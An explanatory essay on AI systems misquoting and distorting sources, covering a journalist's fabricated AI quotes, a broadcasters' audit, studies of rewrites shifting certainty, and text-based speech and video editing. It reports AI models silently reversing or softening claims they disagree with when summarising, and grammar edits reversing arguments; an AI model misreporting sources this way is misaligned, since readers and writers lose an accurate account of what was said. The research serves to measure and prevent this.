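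### Fifteen of Peter Vandermeersch's newsletters

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and ran the Irish arm of the publisher Mediahuis before becoming the group's fellow for "Journalism and Society". In October 2025 he began a newsletter, much of it about maintaining journalistic standards in the age of AI. In March 2026 *NRC* reported that it could not find many of his quotations in the articles and studies he cited. *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that 15 of 53 posts contained quotations that were AI-generated or otherwise fabricated. Desmarais writes in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (2026) that seven of the people Vandermeersch quoted confirmed they had never made the statements. Mediahuis suspended him, and two of its newspapers took down posts they had republished.

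In *I am admitting my mistake* (2026), Vandermeersch says he summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Notebook and worked from the summaries. He writes that he "wrongly put words into people's mouths" when he should have presented them as paraphrases, and that some of the words reflected his own interpretation. But he complains that language models produce "irresistible quotes", which suggests that the software sometimes wrote the quotations itself. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) asks which it was. If the tools invented direct speech, he failed to verify it. If he turned indirect summaries into direct speech himself, he also broke a basic rule of quotation.

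Neither account excuses the quotation he attributed to Emily Bell, a journalism professor at Columbia University: "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". When *NRC* asked whether she had said it, Bell replied, "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot." In CJR, she rejected the idea that such words were mislabelled paraphrases, because she could find nothing for them to paraphrase. An editor could have repaired the Ars Technica article by pasting in real sentences from Shambaugh's blog, but Bell's quotation had no original, and removing the quotation marks would still have misreported her opinion.

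Vandermeersch also admits that he knew for some time that some of the quotations were wrong and did not correct them. This is arguably the more serious lapse, because liability for libel can depend on what a publisher knew, and newsroom rules call for prompt correction.

### The broadcasters' audit

Two journalists' cases cannot show how common the problem is. The largest count for news comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an audit that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC and published in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from real audiences and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, but none asked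 for quotations.

Journalists then graded 2,709 answers, checking whether each direct quotation matched the cited source and was attributed to the right speaker. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 percent had significant problems with quotation. Gemini had the highest rate, at 20 percent of 290 answers, and Copilot the lowest, at 4 percent of 190, though Copilot also quoted least often. That leaves a combined rate of roughly one answer in ten for ChatGPT and Perplexity. These figures count answers, and an answer with three accurate quotations and one invented one can count as bad, so the share of bad quotations may be lower.

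The broadcasters collected the answers in late May and early June 2025 from the free versions of the four products. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI and Google have long since released better models. The percentages describe what an ordinary user got in mid-2025 and may not match today's error rates.

The audit's examples will probably stay useful longer than its percentages. A German broadcaster had correctly reported the European Parliament's position on Türkiye, that "EU membership criteria are not up for negotiation". Perplexity's version said that the criteria "remain unmet", which changed a refusal to negotiate the criteria into a judgment that Türkiye had not met them. In another case, Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had said of the American tariffs, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets reported that he had denounced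 a "stupid" trade war, with only "stupid" in quotation marks. ChatGPT quoted him as saying "stupid trade war", attributing the reporters' words "trade war" to him.

### "Savage pay cuts", word by word

The BBC also asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. This was one of its own extra questions, so the answer is not one of the 1,053. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity's answer attributed a sentence to Sharon Graham, general secretary of the trade union Unite, and cited a BBC article that had quoted her differently.

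| Graham, in the BBC's report | Perplexity's version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "The bottom line is that" | Left out | The signal that this is her main point |
| "our members" | "Our members" | Only the capital letter, which hides the cut |
| "can't afford to have" | "cannot withstand" | Money becomes endurance; casual speech becomes formal |
| "savage" | "drastic" | An accusation of cruelty becomes a description of size |
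| "pay cuts" | "pay reductions" | A plain phrase becomes an official one |
| "of up to £8,000" | "of up to £8,000" | Nothing |
| "with no mitigation" | "without any compensation" | Any softening of the blow becomes a payment |

Half of the fourteen words in the false version are Graham's. It keeps the £8,000 figure and the hedge "up to", without which every worker would seem to be losing that much. A copy editor might make most of the substitutions in ordinary prose, but together they make an angry union leader sound like someone from human resources, which would mislead readers about how she talks to employers in a dispute.

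The last substitution also changes what Graham appears to want. A council could mitigate a pay cut by phasing it in, or by moving workers into better-paid jobs, without compensating anybody. A negotiator who read the false version might conclude that the union wanted a cash settlement. A court probably would not call this a material change in meaning, because it does not damage her reputation, but a newspaper would still have to correct it.

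The same answer contained two other quotations, one attributed to Unite and one to Birmingham City Council, that looked just as authentic to a reader. The BBC could not find either in the cited sources and judged both to be made up.

### How often models quoted exactly in 2026

Newer models can copy text almost perfectly when the prompt supplies the source and requires exact copying. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 medical questions written by another model, along with relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The prompt required each model to follow every clinical claim with a short quotation copied verbatim from a named section. Software then checked whether each quotation appeared in that section, allowing for small differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle.

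In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) had models turn ten invented interviews into education plans for children with special needs. Each plan was supposed to quote the parent's concerns. The prompt asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but did not tell the models to copy those words exactly.

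| Model | Did the prompt demand exact words? | Quotations found verbatim | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 100% of 1,065 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | 100% of 682 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 97.4% of 960 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 69.0% of 783 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 66.2% of 450 | Zhang and colleagues |
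| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 38 of 40 (95%) | Chen and Ou |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 34 of 36 (94%) | Chen and Ou |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 15 of 32 (47%) | Chen and Ou |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 13 of 32 (41%) | Chen and Ou |

GPT-5.4 appears in both studies, and its rate fell by half when the prompt did not insist on exact words. The missing instruction is a likely but unproven reason, because the studies also differed in language, task and kind of source, and 32 quotations is a small sample. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick copied faithfully without the explicit instruction, so models evidently differ in how they handle a phrase like "own words", and it is safer to request exact wording directly.

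The smaller models misquoted about a third of the time even when clearly told to copy. The conditions were also favourable, because Zhang and colleagues gave the models the guidelines and wrote questions that the guidelines would answer. An assistant answering a question about the news often has to find its own sources, as those in the broadcasters' audit did.

### Why generated text drifts from its source

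A language model generates text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates how likely each piece in its vocabulary is to come next, given the prompt and the text so far. The program picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If Graham's sentence is in the prompt, "savage" will be a very likely continuation of "can't afford to have", but "drastic" will also have some probability, because it fits. An opening quotation mark makes the source's own words more likely, but the program still generates them piece by piece instead of copying them directly.

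A small chance of error on each word adds up over a sentence. Graham's original has 21 words. If a model had a 99 percent chance of copying each word correctly, and errors were independent, its chance of copying the whole sentence correctly would be 0.99²¹, or about 81 percent. At 99.9 percent per word, it would be about 98 percent. Real errors are not independent, because each word depends on the ones before it. Once "cannot" has replaced "can't", formal words such as "withstand" and "reductions" fit better. The false quotation has this pattern, although nobody outside Perplexity can say how that answer came about.

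Training affects how often a model quotes exactly. Chen and Ou took a small open model that copied only 7 of 28 parent quotations exactly and trained it further on 582 examples in which verbatim quotation was the convention. It then copied 17 of 21. Training can also make exact quotation less likely, because assistants are trained heavily on summarising, which calls for rewording.

The problem is worse when the prompt doesn't include the source, perhaps because a website blocks automated readers or the user supplied only a summary. The model then has only the gist and whatever it retained from training, so it will most likely produce a fluent sentence in roughly the right style. People call this a *hallucination*. People also remember wording loosely. Bell seems to have remembered her "immersive understanding" line as "immersive knowledge" when she wrote about hunting for its source.

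### A check that needs no AI

Testing whether a quotation is verbatim is much easier than producing one, and ordinary software can do it in a fraction of a second:

1. Open the original document or transcript, not an assistant's summary of it.
2. Normalise both texts, so that curly and straight quotation marks count as the same character and line breaks or double spaces become single spaces.
3. Search the source for the quotation as one unbroken run of characters, known to programmers as an exact *substring*.
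4. If the search finds it, keep the quotation marks. If not, remove them and treat the words as a paraphrase, which somebody must then check for meaning.

Checking the quotations against Shambaugh's blog this way would have stopped both of the false ones above. The same check would have stopped Perplexity's version of Graham's words, whose longest match with the original is "of up to £8,000". The fourth step would not have made Bell's line acceptable, because a paraphrase also needs a source, and a writer who can't find one should delete the sentence.

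Normalising text before matching quotations takes some care. Chen and Ou deleted all the spaces, which is harmless in Chinese, but in English it would make "now here" match "nowhere". When they also ignored differences in punctuation, GPT-5.4's score rose from 15 to 19 of 32. Ignoring a stray comma is reasonable, but ignoring a question mark is risky, since "You're closing the clinic?" and "You're closing the clinic" are different remarks. The match should also begin and end at whole words, so that the quotation "fair" doesn't match "unfair" in the source.

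To check a quotation containing an ellipsis, a program can search the source for the words on either side separately, in order. It should also limit the gap between them or show an editor what was left out. Otherwise it will approve a quotation that joins two remarks made 55 minutes apart, like those joined in the *Panorama* film.

An exact match shows only that the quoted words appear in the source. In the broadcasters' audit, an answer from ChatGPT attributed the phrase "balanced and fair", about a minerals deal with the United States, to President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine. The cited article contained the phrase but correctly attributed it to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. A program would have to check the speaker as well as the words to catch that error. A check of the words alone would also have passed ABC's clip of Frederick Price, which matched his sermon word for word.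 It would pass "We may have to close the clinic" without the director's condition, and it can't determine whether a quotation is the most important thing she said or the most alarming.

A quotation can also be genuine but fail to support the claim it accompanies. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37 percent of them. One answer said that a pregnant woman should be counselled about taking low-dose aspirin daily, starting from the twelfth week. The quoted guideline text recommended counselling about the aspirin but did not mention when to start. Most of the missing support was elsewhere in the sections given to the model, so the claims were often sound, but a doctor who relied on the quotations would have verified less of the advice than she thought. In other answers the claim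 was stronger than the quotation, with "must" where the guideline had "should".

The check makes the opposite mistake with translations. When a Spanish newspaper translates a quotation from the clinic director, every word fails the check, whether the translation is careful or careless. An editor can only tell which it is by comparing its meaning with that of her original words.

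## Rewriting for style: experiments on whether meaning survives

An exact-match check is useless on a polished essay, as it is on a translation, because the writer asked for different words. But she still expects the essay to express her own opinion. Someone who asks an AI assistant to fix a draft's grammar may only skim the result before sending it out under her name, and she can easily miss a change in meaning when the sentence is fluent, just as Ars Technica missed the fabricated quotations.

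*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars in the style of an opinion piece for a local newspaper. An expert then commented on the draft, and the student revised it. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

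The study used five instructions: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise it for grammar, finish it as though the draft were only a first paragraph, and expand on its ideas. The study calls the second a "minimal" edit, which is a poor name for a request to rewrite, and large changes under it are unsurprising. Only the grammar instruction resembles a request to polish.

### A grammar edit that reversed an argument

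One student ended by doubting that the United States was ready for self-driving cars. Claude 3.5 Haiku revised the passage for grammar.

| Student's draft | After the grammar edit | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "would cause lingering tension" | "would cause tension and last until production costs are reduced" | New claim about costs |
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" | Comparison reversed |
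| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" | Hedge removed |
| Nothing | "until we can implement them efficiently" | New condition, which assumes the cars are worth having |

The draft had no grammatical error that required these changes. The new version is also incoherent, because it says the cars' benefits outweigh their drawbacks and gives that as the reason for not being ready for them. A hurried reader could miss the swap, since the sentence still compares good points with bad ones and reaches a negative conclusion.

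GPT-5 mini's grammar edit of another essay softened a student's firm opposition to the cars. The student had concluded that they "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". In the edited version, they "are likely to be" a hindrance "in the near term", and society should continue "cautious, well-regulated testing", which the student had not proposed. The edit also introduced a factual error by calling Washington, D.C., a state. The draft did contain an error, a sentence that began with a lower-case "additional", which the student corrected by changing one letter.

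In the main experiment, however, the models received the expert's comments on content and language along with the request for grammar corrections. Both the second student and GPT-5 mini added an explanation of what a hacker might do to a car, probably because the expert had asked for one. Correcting only the grammar conflicts with following advice about the argument, so some of the rewriting may be an attempt to follow that advice. This doesn't excuse the reversed comparison, since no sensible expert would have asked for it.

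### What embedding distance can show

To compare all the essays at once, Abdulhai and colleagues used *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which act as the coordinates of a point, and it places texts with similar words and topics near each other. Researchers often compare two such lists, *u* and *v*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

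A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

On a map made from these points, the students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and in roughly the same direction, into an area where no student's essay had been. The models' grammar edits moved the essays much further with the expert's comments than without them. On one embedding model's scale, GPT-5 mini's edits moved the essays by 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without them, and Gemini's by 0.033 and 0.012.

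The map is good evidence that models rewrite more than people do and make different writers sound alike, but weak evidence that the essays' meaning changed, because embeddings respond strongly to wording and topic. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) measured how close several sentences came to "Global warming is real." A widely used embedding model scored the denial, "Global warming is a hoax," at 0.81 and the emphatic agreement, "There is no doubt that global warming is real," at only 0.78. Embedding models learn what a word means from the words around it, and people use "real" and "hoax" in much the same sentences. After the researchers retrained the model on examples of negation and hedging, the denial scored 0.39 and the agreement 0.85.

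Some AI systems nevertheless use such scores to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested one that raised an alarm when similarity fell below 0.60, and it caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness scored 0.96. Weakening "must" to "should" was among the kinds of change the scores handled worst. Frias's test sets were small, and the strongest embedding models did separate reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both kinds of pair had the same amount of wording in common. The scores therefore carry some information about whether the meaning changed, but a single cut-off does not extract it reliably.

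The best evidence that editing changed the meaning of the student essays is the edited passages themselves. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count. Their main figure, a rise of nearly 70 percent in the share of essays that stayed neutral, comes from a separate experiment in which people wrote about money and happiness. It covers participants who had a model generate much of their text, so it is poor evidence about the effects of polishing.

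### How often a rewrite changes the certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, did count, by looking at one part of meaning, how sure a text sounds. If c(x) is the certainty that a source text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c(y) is the certainty of its rewrite, the shift is

δ = c(y) − c(x)

*Certainty distortion* is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. δ is positive when a rewrite turns "may cause" into "causes", and negative when it turns "shows" into "suggests".

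The researchers could not measure c directly from a sentence, so they had GPT-5.4 mini compare each source with its rewrite and choose which sounded more certain, if either did. They ran every comparison twice, with the order swapped, and treated contradictory answers as a tie. The sources were 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased all of these sources, rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times*, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

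| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray report, paraphrased | X-ray report, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The first column is the most troubling, because someone who asks for a paraphrase has given the model no reason to make a finding sound bolder or weaker. Journalists also drop hedges, and the same measure found a shift in 23.9 percent of human-written news versions of the findings. That is well below any model's rate, but the comparison is rough because the journalists had other information and purposes.

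In most combinations of model and subject, the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were both roughly even on science, and Llama lowered the certainty of X-ray reports more often than it raised it. In one rewrite, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size." A patient would welcome the plainer sentence, but it omits that the radiologist was reporting an impression and had put the heart at the upper end of the normal range, both of which a doctor might want to know.

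The importance of these percentages depends on whether readers notice such shifts, and people often disagree about them. When the researchers had 129 people judge 240 pairs of texts, agreement was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One rewrite changed the claim that a strong social media presence "may be more important" in fashion than a contract with a top agency to say that it "can matter more". GPT-5.4 mini rated the rewrite as more certain, while an older automated measure rated it as less certain. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human answer better than a typical individual did, so the totals are more trustworthy than the rating of any one pair. Still, a rate of 60 percent includes many shifts that a reasonable reader would dispute or never notice.

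Small shifts in meaning can add up over several rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the X-ray sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. The scientific findings, however, changed mostly in the first round. A radiologist's sentence might be rewritten with an assistant's help for a summary, then a letter, then a patient leaflet, and the leaflet's readers would be unlikely to check whether the radiologist had written "appears".

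Larger models helped only sometimes. When rewriting news, Claude Opus 4.7 distorted certainty in 55.7 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent for Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 nano. Stronger models released since then may do better.

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the prompt, one at a time: to keep the meaning intact, to avoid inventing content, and to avoid changing the certainty. Together they cut distortion from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news. The instruction to preserve meaning did not weaken the bias towards greater certainty, which roughly disappeared only when the prompt mentioned certainty. Even then, about four in ten rewrites changed the certainty, with increases and decreases about equally common.

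### Asking a second model to check

A second model might catch the changes in meaning that an editing model makes. Kaliutau (2026) tested this in *Same Change, Different Meaning* with 80 short passages written by various language models. He planted one change in each, such as "some" to "all", or "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true figure of 1.49 percent would fit "roughly" but not "exactly".

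Four models then compared each altered passage with its source and decided whether the meaning had survived. In one version of the test, the planted change was the only difference. In the second, a model had also reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. In the third, the models checked those reworded passages using a list of things to compare, including qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and claims about causes. The table shows how many altered passages each model wrongly approved.

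| Checker | Planted change only | Surrounding prose reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with usable answers in both versions, rewording the surrounding text raised the rate of wrong approvals by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points, depending on the checker. The checklist then lowered it by 24.0 to 76.0 points.

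In at least one case, DeepSeek identified the changed word in a reworded passage but still approved it. The source had "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the altered passage had "always" instead of "often". DeepSeek rejected this change when it was the only one, but approved the reworded passage on the grounds that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift does not alter overall meaning". With the checklist, it rejected the same reworded passage and cited the change of frequency. The checklist also required models to reject a passage whose certainty had changed even if the gist matched, so it may have worked partly by setting a stricter standard for "the same meaning", as well as by directing attention to the right words.

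The study has several limitations. One annotator chose the planted changes, and one model did all the rewording. When an assistant reviewed 24 of the reworded passages, 20 seemed to contain further changes of meaning, so the checkers were not judging quite the same edit with only the surrounding text reworded. If anything, the extra changes make the wrong approvals look worse, but they also gave a checker with the checklist more reasons to reject.

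Kaliutau also did not measure how often the checklist leads a model to reject a good paraphrase. A checker that rejected everything would have scored perfectly in the last column. The test did include copies changed only by an added heading. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 of those, up from 4 of 78 without it. The other three checkers accepted them all, but these copies are much easier to judge than a faithful rewrite of every sentence.

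### When the source contradicts the model

The studies so far treat unwanted changes as a matter of style or carelessness. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to alter a claim that conflicts with what it has learned. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. Each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study, and the two in a pair differed only in that claim. One made a claim the models would accept, and the other made a conflicting claim, often a false or offensive one. The models had to summarise each document in one sentence.

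The researchers counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, whether or not the model believed it. The summary could also add a clearly separate note of disagreement. They were looking for silent alteration. Their rubric gives the example of a document in which a study confirms that 2 + 2 = 5, and a summary that corrects the arithmetic but misreports the document by stating that the study confirms that 2 + 2 = 4.

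All 22 models and training versions were less faithful to the disagreeable documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on safety-related documents it refused to write a summary in 46.6 percent of cases and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3 percent. A refusal may be unhelpful, but it doesn't misrepresent what someone said. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, was more dangerous in this respect because it silently reversed 46.9 percent of the safety-related claims.

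Tulu 3's developers published versions from several stages of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when the problem grew. Before *preference training*, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and make the preferred one more likely, the model reversed only 6.2 percent of those claims. Its overall gap rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points during preference training. The researchers then trained a smaller model with and without the examples meant to teach safe behaviour. Removing those examples made it 7.5 points more faithful on safety-related documents, but narrowed the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Safety examples thus seem to explain part of the problem on sensitive topics and little of it elsewhere. Rebuilding the preference pairs so that the faithful summaries were the preferred answers cut the gap roughly in half.

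Telling the models to report only what the document stated, without adding opinions, helped most of them but made five of the fifteen worse. Before this instruction, Gemma 3 12B, one of the five, had often repeated a sensitive claim accurately and added a separate note. The instruction forbade such notes, and the model's faithfulness on those documents fell by 26.3 points.

Summarising an invented study differs from tidying someone's prose, so these rates cannot predict how often a grammar edit would do the same. The researchers also tested the models on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, seven models misreported between 37 and 46 percent of the posts, mostly by softening the claim. They reversed a claim only twice in 4,592 responses. Softening a claim still misrepresents the person who wrote the post, though it is easier to excuse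 than reversing it. For example, a doctor who wants to respond to a patient's belief about vaccines needs to know how firmly the patient holds it.

### What "without changing the meaning" has to specify

Many style guides and instructions to assistants allow edits that do not change the meaning. The rule is sound, but it doesn't specify how much of the meaning has to survive. The material-change test in libel law allows differences that leave the gist intact, and DeepSeek applied a similar standard when it accepted "always". That standard suits a court deciding whether to award damages, but it is too loose for a scientist whose claim is true with "often" and false with "always", or for a student whose "perhaps" honestly expressed her uncertainty about her conclusion.

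Instructions to an assistant work better if they specify what must stay the same. Obvious candidates are hedges, quantities, negations, conditions and claims about causes, because changing one or two words can alter any of them. The evidence for specifying them is encouraging but incomplete, since four in ten rewrites still shifted in meaning when the prompt asked the assistant to preserve certainty.

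Keeping the edit small also helps. A writer who wants her grammar corrected can ask for a list of proposed corrections, each beside the original sentence, instead of a new draft. She could then accept the capital letter in "Additional" and refuse "in the near term". With a finished rewrite, she has to find the changes herself, and Kaliutau's results suggest that a model, at least, is more likely to accept a changed claim when the text has been extensively reworded.

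Suppose the clinic director asks an assistant to polish "We may have to close the clinic if the grant fails", and it returns "Without new funding, the clinic will be forced to close." The new sentence is crisper and keeps a condition, but "may" has become "will", and money from any source, not just the grant, would now save the clinic. If the director notices these changes and likes them, she is free to make the stronger claim and can publish the sentence as her own, but a reporter who asked for the same polish could not make that choice for her.

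## Replacing words inside a recording

A reporter can change the clinic director's "may" to "will" in print by typing the new word. Making the same change in a recording used to require another recording of her saying "will", preferably in the same room and tone of voice. Software can now supply the missing word. An editor changes the transcript, and the program changes the recording to match.

Some programs that display a transcript cannot replace spoken words. Adobe's *Edit video using generated transcript*, an October 2025 help page for its Firefly video editor, describes a tool in which deleting a phrase from the transcript removes the matching frames, but typing over a word corrects only the transcript. None of the options on the page generates new speech. An editor could use this tool to join two remarks made 55 minutes apart by deleting everything between them, but she could not add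 a word that the speaker never said.

### How "spider" became "fox"

Fried, Tewari and colleagues (2019), in *Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video*, built an early system that could add such words. In one example an actress says "spider", and the edited film shows her saying "fox", which she never says in the original footage. The system works in six steps:

1. It splits the transcript into *phonemes*, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another, and finds when each one starts and ends in the video.
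2. It fits a three-dimensional model of the speaker's head to every frame. The model uses 257 numbers: 80 for the shape of the face, 80 for how it reflects light, 64 for expression, 27 for the lighting, and six for the position and angle of the head.
3. It converts "fox" into phonemes and searches the footage for moments when the speaker's mouth made similar shapes. Phonemes that look alike on the lips form a group called a *viseme*. Since "f" and "v" belong to the same viseme, the system can take the start of "fox" from "viper" and the rest from "ox".
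4. It stretches or shortens these snippets to the right length and smooths the expression for 67 milliseconds around each join. The head's movement comes from footage around the edit, so the new mouth fits the old pose.
5. It replaces the lower face with a computer-drawn one. A neural network trained on footage of that speaker then turns the result into realistic frames, filling in the teeth and the inside of the mouth.
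6. The film is still silent, so the editor adds synthetic speech or has the performer record the new words.

The third step is a trade-off between accuracy and smoothness. The cost of using a phoneme *v* from the footage in place of a phoneme *w* from the new word is

cost = d(|v| + |w|) + χ · | |v| − |w| |

where |v| and |w| are the two durations and χ is a small constant. The value of d is 0 for the same phoneme, 0.5 for a different phoneme in the same viseme, and 1 for a different viseme. Long mismatches therefore cost more, because viewers are likelier to notice them. The search also penalises short snippets, since every extra join is another place where the picture might jump.

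The sixth step limited what the system could do. Unless they noted otherwise, Fried and colleagues used real recordings of the performer saying the new words, so a typical example had a synthetic mouth and a real voice. The system also needed about an hour of footage for its best results, so a short clip of the clinic director would have been of little use. Training the network took 42 hours, and the search for each insertion took between ten minutes and two hours.

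To test the software, the researchers filmed two people saying six sentences each, plus a variant of each sentence with one or more words changed. They then used the software to turn the originals into the variants. A group of 138 people watched the resulting 36 clips and rated their agreement with "This video clip looks real to me" on a five-point scale, with 4 or 5 counting as "real". Across 2,993 responses, they rated the edited clips real 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for the originals and 82.2 percent for the filmed variants.

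The participants knew that the study was about video editing, which probably explains why they doubted roughly a fifth of the genuine clips. People watching the news have no such warning and might accept more of the edited clips. But real-world footage is often harder to edit. For example, a hand passing in front of the speaker's mouth caused visible faults.

A year later, Yao, Fried and colleagues (2020) described a method in *Iterative Text-based Editing of Talking-heads Using Neural Retargeting* that needed only two or three minutes of video of the target speaker. They filmed a different actor for an hour as he read sentences covering the common combinations of English sounds, and trained the software to adapt his mouth movements to the target speaker's face. A faster search cut the time for a six-word edit from hours to about 40 seconds. Viewers rated whole-sentence edits as real 56.2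 percent of the time and phrase edits 64.9 percent.

The newer tool could also add a smile, or make a speaker look energetic or seem to mumble. Such an edit can mislead people without changing a word. If an edit made the director smile while she told residents that the clinic might close, she would seem not to care.

### Filling a gap in the sound

Newer systems also generate the voice, usually by treating the edit as a gap to fill. *CosyEdit* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The software matches the original transcript to the recording, compares the original and new transcripts to find the changed words, and *masks* (hides) the sound where the change belongs. A model then generates new sound for the gap, and the software joins it to the recording on either side.

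Developers can train such a model without any examples of edited speech. They take a genuine recording, hide part of it, and train the model to restore the missing part from the transcript and the surrounding sound. An editor later gives the model a transcript with different words in the gap. In symbols, the model estimates

P(s_new | s_before, s_after, text)

where each *s* is a series of codes standing for short slices of sound, and *text* is the new transcript. The sound on both sides carries the speaker's voice, pace and pitch, along with the hiss of the microphone and the echo of the room, so the new word can match all of them. *LLaDA-TTS* (2026) also masks a few codes on either side of the edit, to smooth the transitions, and freezes everything else.

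Some models fill the gap from left to right, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the word. In *Multi Codec Discrete Diffusion Model for Text Guided Speech Inpainting and Editing*, Shoham, Dror and colleagues (2026) instead fill the whole gap in repeated passes, starting with the coarse features of the sound and adding detail. With *Ming-UniAudio* (2025), the editor describes the change in ordinary language, and the model writes out the new text before producing the speech.

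Researchers mainly judge the results by asking listeners to rate how natural the speech sounds, usually out of 5, and by running a speech recogniser on it to see what share of the words differ from the intended text. In *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics*, Ren, Yi and colleagues (2026) used both methods to compare their system with VoiceCraft, an open model from 2024. Fifteen people rated 90 samples.

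| Edit | Word errors, VoiceCraft | Word errors, new system | Naturalness, VoiceCraft | Naturalness, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert words | 10.7% | 4.5% | 3.62 | 4.01 |
| Delete words | 17.0% | 6.9% | 3.34 | 3.88 |
| Replace words | 12.0% | 4.1% | 3.57 | 3.96 |

Both systems did worst at deletion, though it sounds like the easiest edit. VoiceCraft often failed to stop generating in time and added stray speech.

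Edited speech now comes close to genuine speech on these measures. Listeners in the test by Chen and colleagues gave the edited clips 4.15 and untouched recordings 4.21, although they rated the untouched ones only for intelligibility. In *EditVoice* (Deng, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a speech recogniser made errors on 4.4 percent of the words in the edited clips and 5.6 percent in the originals. Garbled words will therefore rarely reveal an edit, though the lower error rate doesn't make edited speech better than real speech.

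Deng and colleagues also measured how much of the original recording survived. When separate software located the words to change, their system kept 76.7 percent of the original sound. When the model itself determined what to alter, it kept only 31.5 percent, and the other systems of that kind in their comparison regenerated the entire utterance. An editor who changes one word with such a tool may therefore replace the speaker's delivery of every other word too, making the whole clip cloned speech even if it sounds like a recording with one repair.

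Video tools have adopted the same approach. *FacEDiT* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2025) masks the movement of the face around the edited words and fills it in from the new speech, which VoiceCraft supplies, and the movement on either side. The paper's example is a director of *Titanic* who decides after filming that Rose should say "I'll never let go no matter what happens, Jack". *EditYourself* (Flynn, Paier and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by the company Pipio AI, generates new footage, including body movement, when the added words make a clip longer. The 2019 system had to slow down existing footage to make room.

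### Fillers, slips and words never spoken

Flynn and colleagues list removing filler words, fixing fumbled lines and updating facts as ordinary uses of their tool. These edits have very different effects on what an audience believes.

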